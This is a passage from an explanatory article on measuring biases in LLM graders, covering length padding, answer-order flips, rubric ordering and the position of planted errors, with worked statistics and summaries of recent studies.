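Suppose that 12% of the scores (24 answers) changed on a plain re-run. Some of the 25% that changed after padding would then have changed anyway. Subtracting 12% from 25% does not give the share of answers that padding affected, though, because noise can also cancel an effect. The mean shift is easier to interpret. Noise should raise scores about as often as it lowers them, so a re-run should have a mean shift near zero, and a split of 40 rises to 10 falls is far from even.

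This calculation treats the 200 answers as independent. If the tester instead gets 200 shifts by making four padded copies of each of 50 answers, the shifts for copies of the same answer will tend to be similar, and the interval above will usually be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the same problem by resampling whole questions, with all their reworded copies, to estimate uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired and grouped data, and another for calculating in advance how many questions to include in a test.

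*A Calibrated Instrument* also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference, which is worth copying. If the tester had decided that an average shift below a quarter of a mark was harmless, the padding result would pass because its whole interval lies below 0.25, even though the effect is almost certainly real. But it would be a mistake to test 15 answers, get an interval from −0.4 to +0.6, and conclude that the grader ignores length, because that interval includes shifts larger than a quarter of a mark.

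### The standardised effect

A shift of 0.15 is larger relative to a 5-point scale than to a 100-point scale. To compare shifts across scales, researchers divide the mean shift by one of two standard deviations and report the result as Cohen's *d*.

- **The spread of the shifts.** In the example this is 0.48, and 0.15 / 0.48 = 0.31. Statisticians write this version as *d*z.
- **The spread of the scores themselves.** If the marks have a standard deviation of 1.0 both before and after padding, 0.15 / 1.0 = 0.15. *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?*, a study of colour words, reports both versions and calls this one *d*av.

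So the same data give an effect size of 0.31 or 0.15. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so one figure is above the threshold for a small effect and the other is below it. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these thresholds arbitrary and prefers to compare an effect with related ones and explain its practical consequences.

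Lakens also gives the formula that connects the two. When the original and altered scores have the same standard deviation *S* and a correlation *r*, the spread of the shifts is

*S* × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

The two versions are equal when *r* is 0.5. Two copies of one answer usually get similar marks, so *r* is much higher (about 0.89 in the example) and *d*z is larger than *d*av. If a grader added exactly a tenth of a mark to every padded answer, its shifts would have no spread and *d*z would be infinite. *d*av is more useful for seeing how much padding raises marks. *d*z is useful for planning, because it determines how many answers the tester needs to detect the effect.

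Reports must therefore name the divisor. Walsh and Ivan use the term "paired Cohen's *d*", which does not specify it, but their divisor can be inferred from their numbers. When they randomly altered 40% of the characters, the average score fell by 0.87, and they reported an effect of −0.70. The scores had standard deviations of 1.17 before and 1.29 after, and dividing by the average of those gives −0.71, so they evidently used the spread of the scores.

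### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

The Judge Reliability Harness is free software that carries out much of this procedure. RAND released it in February 2026, and in March Dev and colleagues published a paper in which they tried it on four graders: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o mini wrote the altered answers, Gemini 3 Pro checked them, and people could then accept, edit or reject each one.

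Three of the four benchmarks use single responses. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety, HarmBench covers harmful content, and PERSUADE supplies the school essays marked from 1 to 6. Graders mostly give a yes-or-no verdict on the first two. The table shows how often the graders returned the expected score, averaged over all four benchmarks.

| What the grader received | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
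|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered duplicates | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Changed layout (three tests) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Shorter version | 72.5% | – | 47.5% |
| Rewritten to reverse the correct verdict | 50.0% | 63.3% | – |
| New essays written for each mark | – | – | 68.0% |

The graders did worst on essays. Averaged over the tests, they matched the expected score 63% to 79% of the time on FORTRESS and 61% to 74% on HarmBench, but only 37% to 53% on the PERSUADE essays. Part of the gap comes from the scale, because a random guess is right half the time with two options but only a sixth of the time with six. An essay mark that is off by one also counts as a miss.

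Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout do more harm than changes in wording. The unaltered duplicates make that doubtful for the essays, because graders matched the expected score on 37.5% of them, no better than on most of the reformatted essays. The software compares each score with an expected score, not with the grader's own score for the original. A grader that scored every essay exactly one point too low would therefore fail all these tests, although its score shift would always be zero.

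The HarmBench results give the claim about layout more support, since all three layout tests came out below the duplicates. Length had no consistent effect across the two benchmarks, as the longer versions were above the duplicates on HarmBench but 18 points below them on FORTRESS.

The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, uses records of AI agents carrying out tasks in several steps. The software edited 16 records so that they broke the rubric and another 16 so that they satisfied it. Human reviewers had to change 14 of the 16 records with planted violations, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered with the edits. On the other three benchmarks, they accepted the edits as they were. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick graded AgentHarm best, with 91% of verdicts correct overall. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 as a grader because Sonnet's explanations often contradicted its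 scores, missed 5 of the 16 planted violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly failed 4 of the 16 records edited to satisfy the rubric.

Llama 4 Maverick had the best average on both yes-or-no benchmarks and came a close second on the essays, at about a twentieth of the cost of Claude or GPT-4o. A more expensive model is not necessarily a better grader, but the samples are too small to rank these four with any confidence.

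Most tests used about ten answers, to limit the cost and the amount of reviewing. With ten answers, one changed verdict moves a grader's result by 10 percentage points, and a grader that gets 5 out of 10 could have a true success rate from about 24% to 76%. Averaging over four graders helps less than it seems to, because all four marked the same altered answers, so one badly edited answer could count against every grader. Dev and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. The software isn't limited to ten answers, and a tester with a few hundred could use it to get much firmer results.

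## Testing the order in which answers are shown

To test for an order effect, a tester shows the grader each pair of answers twice. In the first call, answer X appears as A and answer Y as B. In the second, they swap places and everything else stays the same. If X is the better answer, it should win both times.

Each pair then has one of four outcomes: the same answer wins in both orders, the answer in first place wins both times, the answer in second place wins both times, or at least one order results in a tie. The tester should record all four counts, because the usual summary figures combine them in different ways.

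### Flip rate and first-shown share

The *flip rate* is the share of pairs, among those decided in both orders, whose winner changes when the order is swapped. The *first-shown share* is the share of verdicts on those pairs that go to whichever answer came first. Here are two invented graders, each tested on 100 pairs with no ties:

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer wins both times | 60 | 60 |
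| First-shown answer wins both times | 30 | 20 |
| Second-shown answer wins both times | 10 | 20 |
| **Flip rate** | 40% | 40% |
| **First-shown share** | 60% | 50% |

Grader 1 gives 200 verdicts, two for each pair. The 60 stable pairs add 60 verdicts for the first-shown answer, because the winner is shown first in one of the two calls. The 30 pairs where the grader picks the first-shown answer both times add 60 more, and the 10 where it picks the second-shown answer both times add none. The total is 120 out of 200, or 60%. For Grader 2 the total is 60 + 40 out of 200, or 50%. The order decides the winner equally often for both graders, but Grader 2's total is 50% because it favours first place on as many pairs as it favours second place.

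If *F* is the share of pairs that first place wins twice and *S* is the share that second place wins twice, then:

flip rate = *F* + *S*

first-shown share = 50% + (*F* − *S*) / 2

The distance between the first-shown share and 50% is the grader's *lean*. The lean is at most half the flip rate, so a first-shown share of 60% means that at least 20% of the pairs flipped.

A grader's overall preference for one position matters most when a program always puts the same model's answers first. The flip rate, which is how often swapping the order changes the verdict, matters more to a student whose essay is compared only once.

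Some flips are only noise between repeat runs, so the tester needs to measure that noise by rerunning the same pairs without swapping them. A swap also changes both the position of each answer and its label. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino note in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* that earlier research on multiple-choice questions attributed the bias more to a preference for particular labels, such as "A", than to a preference for particular positions. To separate the two effects, a tester can leave the answers in place and exchange only the labels.

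### Two studies that seem to disagree

In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 graders on 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, at temperature 0 and with ties allowed. The graders' leans, which can be at most 0.5, ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Claude Opus 4.6's lean was 0.004 and GPT-5.4's was 0.083. Among the graders that were also run repeatedly, the median flip rate was about 9%.

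Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the two largest leans, 0.192 and 0.125, even though their verdicts on repeated runs had a Krippendorff's α of 0.992 and 0.988. Qwen and MiniMax M2.7 flipped about equally often, on 18.9% and 18.1% of pairs, but MiniMax's lean was only 0.020. The two invented graders differ in roughly the same way, although MiniMax was also less repeatable than Qwen (α = 0.888), so noise probably caused some of its flips.

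The published leans should be read with caution, because Qwen's lean of 0.192 is larger than its flip rate of 0.189, and by the arithmetic above it should be at most half that rate. Ties could explain the discrepancy. Norman and colleagues' formula doesn't mention them, and if they are counted in the total, they lower every grader's share of verdicts for A. A grader that has no preference for either place and calls 10% of pairs a tie would then give 45% of its verdicts to A and receive a lean of 0.05. Whatever the cause, the flip rates are safer to compare.

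A benchmark that Lech Mazur announced on X in April 2026 (@LechMazur, 2026) found much worse results. Each model compared two lightly edited versions of the same short story, in both orders. The median model changed its choice when the order was reversed on 45% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.4 did so on 66%, the most of any model. On average, models chose the story shown first 63% of the time. They also rated a story 0.26 points higher on a 1-to-7 scale when it came first. The result has held up fairly well in a later run with 193 pairs and 36 models, where the median flip rate was 41.3% and the story shown first gained 0.27 points.

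GPT-5.4 is in both studies, which makes it possible to check the explanations for the gap one at a time.

Part of the gap between a lean of 0.083 and a flip rate of 66% comes from comparing different measures, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the lean. But GPT-5.4's flip rate was still nearly six times as high on the stories (66%) as on MT-Bench (11.4%).

Ties explain some of the rest. Norman and colleagues divide by all the pairs, while Mazur divides only by those the model decided. If a grader declines to choose on half the pairs and flips on 20 out of 100, its flip rate is 20% by one method and 40% by the other. But to get from 11% to 66% in this way, GPT-5.4 would have had to leave about five pairs in six undecided. That is unlikely, since Mazur singled out Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro for deciding only 55% of its pairs. (MiMo also had the lowest flip rate, 20%, so avoiding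 close calls does seem to help.)

Norman and colleagues also switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning (the text a model generates to work through a problem before answering), while Mazur set it to high. The flip rate was higher with more reasoning, so reasoning didn't protect GPT-5.4 from order effects on the stories. Norman and colleagues had predicted that three models built for reasoning would all have leans below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but the study suppressed or limited all three models' reasoning, so this was hardly a fair test of the prediction.

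The remaining difference is in the answers. MT-Bench pairs come from different chatbots, and one answer is often clearly better, whereas Mazur's pairs are two versions of the same story and may be very close in quality.

### Testing whether close answers cause more flips

Norman and colleagues also used the benchmark *JudgeBench*, which has 350 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is objectively correct and the other is wrong, often subtly. The table shows some graders' flip rates on the two benchmarks and how often they picked the correct JudgeBench answer, leaving out ties.

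| Grader | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Correct on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% | 64.5% |

The graders that could usually find the correct answer flipped slightly less often than on MT-Bench, while those that often couldn't flipped two or three times as often. How often a grader flips seems to depend on how well it can tell the answers apart, and a pair that is hard for Llama 3.3 70B to tell apart can be easy for Claude Opus 4.6.

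*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studied the same question on a larger scale, with 15 graders comparing answers from about 40 models on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. On MT-Bench, every answer was compared with one from Vicuna-13B, an early open-weight chatbot, so some pairs were close in quality and others were far apart. The two most consistent graders, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the same verdict in both orders on 82% of the MT-Bench pairs. Noise explains little of the remaining 18%, since GPT-4 gave its most common verdict 97% of the time when it graded the same input three times, even at temperature 1.

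Shi and colleagues found that verdicts became more consistent as the gap in quality between two models grew. The lengths of the question, the answers and the whole prompt were barely related to consistency. But they measured the quality gap from the graders' own verdicts, and counted every inconsistent pair as half a win for each side. If 40% of the pairs are inconsistent, even a model that wins every consistent pair gets a win rate of only 80%, which is 30 points above an even score instead of the maximum 50. Low consistency therefore limits the measured gap, so this way of scoring would produce some of the relationship whatever the graders did.

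Labruna and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the difficulty themselves. They took 7,609 Italian reading questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and had five models choose between them in both orders. The models saw the passage containing the answer in one version of the experiment but not in another. A third version replaced both answers with irrelevant ones, so neither was a sensible choice.

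Labruna and colleagues also used two sets of texts that people had judged. In WebGPT, the models picked the more useful of two long answers to a question. In Winning Arguments, they picked the more persuasive of two replies from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The models did not see the post that the replies were answering, which made the choice harder.

The table shows how much more often a model picked the preferred answer when it came first than when it came second, in percentage points. This difference equals *F* − *S*, or twice the lean. A positive number means the model favoured the answer shown first.

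| Model | With passage | No passage | Irrelevant answers | WebGPT | Winning Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9 | +37 | +54 | +47 | −35 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1 | +3 | −18 | +17 | −52 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2 | +15 | +35 | +30 | −49 |
| Gemini 2 | +2 | −7 | −27 | −5 | −30 |
| Phi-4 14B | +1 | −12 | +42 | +28 | −64 |

When the models were given the passage, order made a difference of one or two points for all of them except Llama. Removing the passage increased the difference for all five models. The answers stayed the same and only the information available to the models changed, so this is the best evidence that uncertainty makes models more sensitive to order. Llama's figures are less exact than they look, because up to a quarter of its replies in the harder versions were neither A nor B. Labruna and colleagues describe the increase as exponential, but three levels of difficulty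 are too few to establish that.

Unsure graders don't always favor one position, though. Gemma's difference barely changed when the passage was removed, and when Soumik gave graders two identical answers, their preference for either position was at most 0.04. Both results measure only the net preference, so flips in opposite directions could have canceled out.

### Which place the grader favours

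The position a grader favours can change with the dataset, so a tester can't assume that it will be the first. All five models favoured the second reply on Winning Arguments. Phi-4 did so by 64 points, although it favoured the first answer by 28 points on WebGPT. Labruna and colleagues suggest that models learned to favour the second reply from online discussions in which a stronger argument often follows a weaker one to rebut it. Nobody has tested that explanation, but the reversal is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

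Shi and colleagues report the direction as a score called preference fairness, from −1 for a grader that always picks first place to +1 for one that always picks second. The raw score uses the number of pairs that first place won twice (*p*) and the number that second place won twice (*r*). Each count is multiplied by its own share of the inconsistent pairs:

*r* × *r*/(*r* + *p*) − *p* × *p*/(*r* + *p*) = *r* − *p*

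After rescaling, preference fairness is *S* − *F*, which is −0.2 for the first invented grader. Claude 3 Haiku scored +0.18 on MT-Bench and +0.75 on DevBench. Its verdicts were consistent on only 23% of DevBench pairs, and the answer shown second must have won nearly all of the rest. GPT-4 slightly favored the second answer on MT-Bench (+0.02) and the first on DevBench (−0.13). Only one of the two benchmarks had a tie option, which might explain these differences, but the paper's main text and appendix disagree about which one it was.

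The quality of the answers can also change which position a model favours. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (*Fragile Preferences*, 2025) studied models choosing between job candidates and between university applicants. The models favoured the first option when all the options were good, and later ones when the quality was lower. A tester who uses only strong answers could therefore find a preference for the first answer, then see the opposite when the model grades a class with many weak answers.

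Yin and colleagues also distinguish flips where the grader has no real preference and order breaks the tie from flips where order overrides a preference. The first kind is fairly harmless if the answers really are equally good. A flip could be either kind on Mazur's stories, where no verdict is known to be correct, but every flip on JudgeBench includes a wrong verdict because one answer is correct.

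Yin and colleagues found that models sometimes favoured the middle option when a prompt contained three or more answers, a bias that a test with two answers can't reveal. Shi and colleagues had four graders pick the best of three answers, moving each answer through all three places. GPT-4o picked the same winner in every arrangement in 68% of cases, down from 76% with pairs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 70% with pairs to 34%. Some drop is expected because three verdicts have to agree instead of two, but GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly handled the longer list poorly.

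### Order effects in school essays

Most of these figures come from chatbot answers and short questions. Essays are longer, and two essays on the same topic can be good or bad in different ways.

Shibata and Miyamura tested five models for *LCES* (2025), a method of scoring essays from many pairwise comparisons. They used two collections of essays: ASAP, written by school students, and TOEFL11, written by non-native speakers taking an English test. They gave each model a rubric, asked it to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, and allowed ties. The table shows how often the verdict changed when they swapped the order of the two essays.

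| Grader | ASAP | TOEFL11 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.8% | 39.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.8% | 51.4% |

The larger models were more consistent, except that GPT-4o was less consistent than the smaller GPT model on TOEFL11. All of these models are old. The rates for the two GPT models are close to what Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench. Shibata and Miyamura drew the pairs at random, so many probably combined a strong essay with a weak one, which would have lowered the rates.

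The flips made the final marks only slightly less accurate. Shibata and Miyamura combined 5,000 comparisons into a score for each essay and measured agreement with human marks on a scale where 1 is perfect. For GPT-4o on ASAP, agreement was 0.649 with one order and 0.653 with both. Mistral 7B on TOEFL11 improved most, from 0.510 to 0.536. Because the sampling put essays in a random order, no essay consistently benefited from its place, and much of the order effect averaged out as noise, which would not happen if a student's result depended on a single comparison.

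No More Marking, a company that organises comparative judging of writing for schools, ran a similar test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model made 398 comparisons among 48 stories by ten-year-olds, at temperature 0, after listing the technical features of each story. Reversing the order changed 23% of the decisions, and the model tended to prefer the second story. Order may not account for all of these changes, although the company attributed them purely to order because the temperature was 0. Ayyagari's re-runs of a later Claude Sonnet model showed that verdicts can change even at that temperature.

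No More Marking compared this 23% flip rate with its records of 37 million decisions by people, who chose the script on the left 51% of the time. It concluded that people have only a tiny bias. Their overall lean is tiny, but 51% is a first-shown share, which can't be compared directly with a flip rate. As the second invented grader shows, we can't tell from a share close to 50% how many individual decisions would change if the order were reversed. To find the human flip rate, the company would have to show the same people the same pairs again in reverse order.

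The company has since become much keener on AI judges. According to *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, the company now uses them in all its national projects, and in one assessment they agreed with 83% of 133,983 decisions by teachers, about as often as teachers typically agree with one another. This level of agreement doesn't rule out an order effect. When order decides the winner and the order is random, the AI should agree with the teacher about half the time. An AI with a flip rate of 34% could therefore still reach 83% agreement if it agreed with the teachers on every other pair.

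### Why the order can change the verdict

The most likely cause is a pair of components that nearly all current language models share. The first is *causal attention*. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and attention is the step in which each token takes in information from others. With causal attention, a token can take in information only from the tokens before it. If answer A is shown first, the model processes it without any information about answer B, but can use answer A when it processes answer B. The model therefore treats the two answers differently even before it starts writing its verdict.

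The second part is *position encoding*, which gives the model each token's position in the sequence. It can make attention between two tokens stronger or weaker depending on how far apart they are. Answer B is closer than answer A to where the model writes its verdict, so swapping the answers also changes these distances.

An intervention called PINE (position-invariant inference) changes both parts without retraining the model. It first lets the tokens in each answer use information from the other answer. It then arranges the answers by how much attention the model gives each one, instead of by their order in the prompt. This attention depends on what the answers contain, so X and Y end up in the same arrangement whichever came first in the prompt, and the verdict stays the same.

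This treatment would remove any order effect, so the effect's disappearance proves little about its cause. Stronger evidence is that the models also got better at grading and at tasks such as answering questions from several retrieved documents, even though interfering with the normal flow of information could easily have made them worse. But these two parts can't be the full explanation, because models that share them favour different places, and Phi-4 favoured different places on different tasks. The design of the model makes an order effect possible, and its training presumably determines the direction and size.

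PINE also doesn't help most people who use graders. As Shi and colleagues point out, methods of this kind need access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide for their leading models. People testing those models can only change the prompt, usually by running the grader with the answers in both orders.

### The order of score options in a rubric

A similar test applies to a grader that marks one answer at a time, if it chooses the score from a list of descriptions. The tester keeps the answer and the descriptions the same, lists the descriptions in a different order, and calculates how much the score changes.

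Reversing the list is a quick first check, but it leaves the middle option in place. The ten balanced orders that Xu and colleagues used also move the middle option. One way to build such a set is to start with 1-2-3-4-5 and repeatedly move the first score to the end until you have five different orders, then do the same with 5-4-3-2-1.

A hypothetical grader can illustrate what such a set does. In 10% of calls, it ignores the answer and picks the top option. In the other 90%, it gives the correct mark.

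| Order of the options | Average for an answer that deserves 5 | Average for an answer that deserves 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 listed first | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 listed first | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| All ten orders | 4.8 | 1.2 |

Reversing the list raises both averages by 0.4, which could matter a good deal for a pass mark. Averaging over the ten orders stops the rubric from pushing all marks up or down, but it doesn't restore the correct marks, because the wasted calls now pull every answer's mark towards the middle of the scale.

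In this example the better answer scores higher in every row. With the real graders that Xu and colleagues tested, reordering the rubric could change which answer scored highest, so the preference for a position in the rubric must have affected some answers more than others. As with pairs, position may matter more when the grader is unsure which description fits, but the changes in ranking don't establish that. Several good answers may also have equal or nearly equal scores on a five-point scale, so a change of one point is enough to change which scores highest.

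## Testing where a statement sits inside an answer

A student can't choose whether a grader sees an essay first or second, but can choose whether the main point comes in the opening sentence or the last. Testers have three ways to find out how much that choice affects the score. For the mitochondria question they might look like this:

| Test | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moved statement | The sentence about ATP comes first. | The same sentence comes last. |
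| Planted error | "Mitochondria have no membranes" comes first. | The same false sentence comes in the middle. |
| Added contradiction | The answer says that mitochondria make ATP. | The answer says that mitochondria make ATP, and later that they make insulin instead. |

Only moving a statement tests placement alone. Both versions contain the same correct sentences, so in a simple factual quiz any change in score beyond noise must come from their order. With a planted error, the result also depends on whether the grader detects the error and how badly it clashes with the surrounding sentences. Adding a contradiction changes the content, so the score should fall even if placement has no effect.

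### Moving a correct statement

Hardly anyone seems to have published a test of whether moving a statement within an answer changes an LLM grader's marks, although some papers treat the effect as established. *SAS-Bench* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states that the position of key phrases can bias a model's marks. Its experiments compare models' marks with experts' marks on 4,109 exam answers, but don't move any phrases. The only citation for the claim is a 2024 paper by Raina, Liusie and Gales, which is about phrases that raise a text's score when added, not about moving phrases within a text.

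Research on search engines comes closer to testing the effect of position. In these studies, a grader reads a query and a passage and rates the passage's relevance, usually from 0 to 3. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) took irrelevant passages and added one sentence that answered the query without using any of the query's main words. Most of the four small open-weight models they tested then gave the passage a 1 or a 2, and rarely a 3. They always put the sentence at the beginning because *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) had found that insertions there had the most influence.

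A grader that gives a higher score when the relevant sentence comes at the beginning isn't necessarily making an error. The scale in *Illusions of Relevance* reserves a 3 for passages "dedicated to the query" and gives a 2 to passages whose answer may be unclear or "hidden amongst extraneous information". A grader that lowers the score when the answer is buried in the middle could be following these instructions.

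*Context Convergence Improves Answering Inferential Questions* (2026) offers a good design for the missing experiment, although it tested language models on answering questions, not on grading. Its passages consist of separate hints that don't refer to one another, so a program can reorder them without changing the meaning. The models generally answered slightly better when the hints that most narrowed down the answer came first. The effect may have been small because the hints were short.

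A tester could build student answers in the same way, from sentences that make sense in any order. The program would move the key sentence through every position and keep the others in their original order. It should also move a neighbouring sentence that earns no marks, because any move can make an answer read less smoothly. Suppose moving the key sentence, about ATP, to the end lowers the average mark by 0.4, and moving the neighbouring sentence, about membranes, to the end lowers it by 0.3. Then about 0.3 of the drop comes from disrupting the answer and about 0.1 from the position of the key sentence.

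### One altered sentence in a Wikipedia passage

The most detailed evidence on placement comes from a planted-error test. Aksoy and colleagues, most of them at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, built each test item as follows:

1. They took a sentence from around the middle of a Wikipedia article.
2. They altered it by inserting "not", by swapping "and" with "or", or by replacing a name, place or date with another from the same article.
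3. They put between zero and nine sentences before it and between zero and nine after it. These came either from the same article or from an unrelated one.
4. They gave a model the passage with and without the alteration and asked how similar the two were in meaning, from 0 to 100.

The tests used ten different numbers of sentences before the statement and ten after it, giving 100 positions. With three kinds of alteration, two kinds of context and seven models, there were 4,200 settings, each tested on at least 100 articles. The models were GPT-4o, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the open-weight Gemma 4.

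Aksoy and colleagues compared the scores for alterations in the first half of the passage with those for alterations in the second half, separately for each combination of model, kind of alteration and kind of context. The difference was statistically significant in 31 of 42 comparisons, and most of the exceptions involved Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But each side of a comparison contained at least 4,500 scores, so even very small differences could be statistically significant.

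Most of the differences were small. When the surrounding sentences came from the original article, the gap between the two averages was about one point or less for five of the seven models. GPT-4o scored passages up to 5.3 points lower when the alteration came early, and Gemma 4 up to 6.0 points lower. For both models the gap was largest for negated sentences.

Averaging over each half of the passage hides some larger differences. GPT-4o's scores for negated sentences differed by up to 16.5 points depending on whether the sentence came first or last in the passage. This figure is the average distance the scores in one set would have to move to match the other set. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was always below 3 points.

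The kind of alteration usually mattered more than its position. On average, GPT-4o scored passages with a negated sentence 37 points lower than passages with a swapped "and" or "or", and for Gemma the difference was 15 points. Scores also varied between repeat runs by a large amount compared with the gap between positions. When the models scored the same pair of single sentences twice at their default settings, the two scores differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average, depending on the model. A one-point gap would be undetectable in a single score but could still shift an average over thousands of scores.

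### The surrounding sentences and the prompt

Gemma's gap shrank when the altered sentence was placed among sentences from an unrelated article. GPT-4o's gap also shrank for negated sentences, but its gaps for the other two alterations changed direction. The effect therefore depends on the surrounding text as well as the sentence's position.

Unrelated surroundings also raised the similarity scores in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and alteration, by up to 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues think the most likely reason is that related text can contradict the altered statement. For example, the rest of a passage about O'Hare may suggest that the airport is busier than its neighbour, contradicting a statement that it is *not*, whereas the rest of a passage about a gangster film has no bearing on the claim.

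Contradiction might explain part of the position gap too. Writers often state something and then build on it, so a negated sentence at the start of a passage may contradict the sentences after it. The experiment can't rule this out, because it changed the position by choosing different surrounding sentences. A passage with the altered sentence first contains the nine sentences that followed it in the article, while a passage with it last contains the nine before it. Moving one sentence within a fixed set of independent sentences would avoid the problem.

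The prompt mattered even more for Gemma. The standard prompt divided the scale into four bands, 0–25, 26–50, 51–75 and 76–100, and described each one. When Aksoy and colleagues removed the bands and kept the rest of the prompt, Gemma's position gap for negated sentences fell from 6.0 points to 0.9. Gemma also became more lenient overall, and its average score for these passages rose from 81 to 91. Greater leniency alone doesn't explain the smaller gap, because the average penalty for a negated sentence fell by about half, from 19 points to 9, while the gap fell by 85%.

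Bands may magnify small differences by making scores jump. In the detailed comparison of positions for negated sentences, 78% of GPT-4o's scores were 25, 26, 50, 51, 75 or 76, the numbers on either side of a boundary between bands. If a score that changes usually moves by a whole band of 25 points, a gap of 5.3 points means roughly one passage in five dropped a band. This explanation is a guess, and Aksoy and colleagues tested only one model, Gemma, without bands.

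They also tried a prompt that had Gemma break each passage in a pair into a list of short factual relations. A program then calculated the score from how far the two lists overlapped. As a control, they compared passages with themselves. Identical passages scored 100 more than 99% of the time under the other prompts, but averaged 58 under this one, because Gemma often broke up the same text differently on each pass. A pair with an altered passage outscored an identical pair of the same length 37% to 41% of the time. Without the control, a tester could have mistaken this noise for an effect of the alterations.

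### How longer passages dilute an error

One changed sentence is half of a two-sentence passage but only a tenth of a ten-sentence one. If a model simply scored the share of unchanged sentences, a passage of *k* sentences would get

100 × (*k* − 1) / *k*

which is 50 for two sentences, 90 for ten and about 95 for nineteen. Aksoy and colleagues used this line as a yardstick. Every model's average score rose with length, as the formula predicts, but the models differed in how severe they were. With the original context, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed above the line at every length, while GPT-4o was below it at nearly every length.

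Models differed widely on both the shortest and the longest passages. When a one-sentence passage was negated, average scores ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When one sentence was negated in a passage of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of pairs at 90 or more, while GPT-4o scored only 16% that high. A fixed threshold such as "at least 90 counts as the same" would therefore mean something different for each model.

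These results don't show that students can hide errors by writing more. A similarity score should rise as the changed part becomes a smaller share of the text, but marking often works differently. If the one false sentence in a nineteen-sentence answer gives the wrong dose of a drug, the eighteen true sentences don't make up for it, and the rubric may require a fail. The similarity models also had the unaltered passage beside the altered one, which made the change easier to find than it would be for someone marking an essay without such a copy.

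### Errors in the middle of long texts

In longer texts, the grader may miss the error. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Long-form RewardBench* on reward models, the graders that developers use to score answers during training. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 requests at eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and made two copies of each answer. They inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy, and a similar but correct or harmless statement at the same place in the other. The grader was correct if it preferred the copy with the correct or harmless statement.

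The matching insertion is a good precaution because any added sentence may interrupt the flow of an answer. If only the faulty copy had one, a grader could mark it down for clumsiness without recognising the error. With an insertion in both copies, clumsiness should affect both scores about equally. Huang and colleagues spread the insertions evenly through the answers and produced 7,200 pairs, but tested only two graders on them.

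GPT-4o was less accurate when the error was in the middle of an answer than when it was near the beginning or end. This resembles the "lost in the middle" pattern that earlier researchers found when language models look for information in long texts. GPT-4o's accuracy also generally declined as the answers got longer. The other grader was a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters that outputs a score directly instead of writing a verdict. Length affected it less, and it was most accurate when the error was near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because both texts in each of its training pairs began with the same instruction, so they differed mostly in their later parts. They didn't test this explanation.

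Financial documents give a similar but messier picture. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted 4,123 errors in 973 documents, nearly all in Chinese. The errors included impossible dates, misused terms and totals that didn't add up. A model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error. He and colleagues divided each document into three parts and reported how well nine models did on each:

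| Model | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 22.67 | 13.07 | 20.63 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 9.32 | 12.01 | 16.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.04 | 9.19 | 16.75 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 7.76 | 6.01 | 9.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.52 | 4.95 | 7.23 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 2.48 | 2.12 | 5.45 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 13.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.55 | 11.06 | 3.56 |
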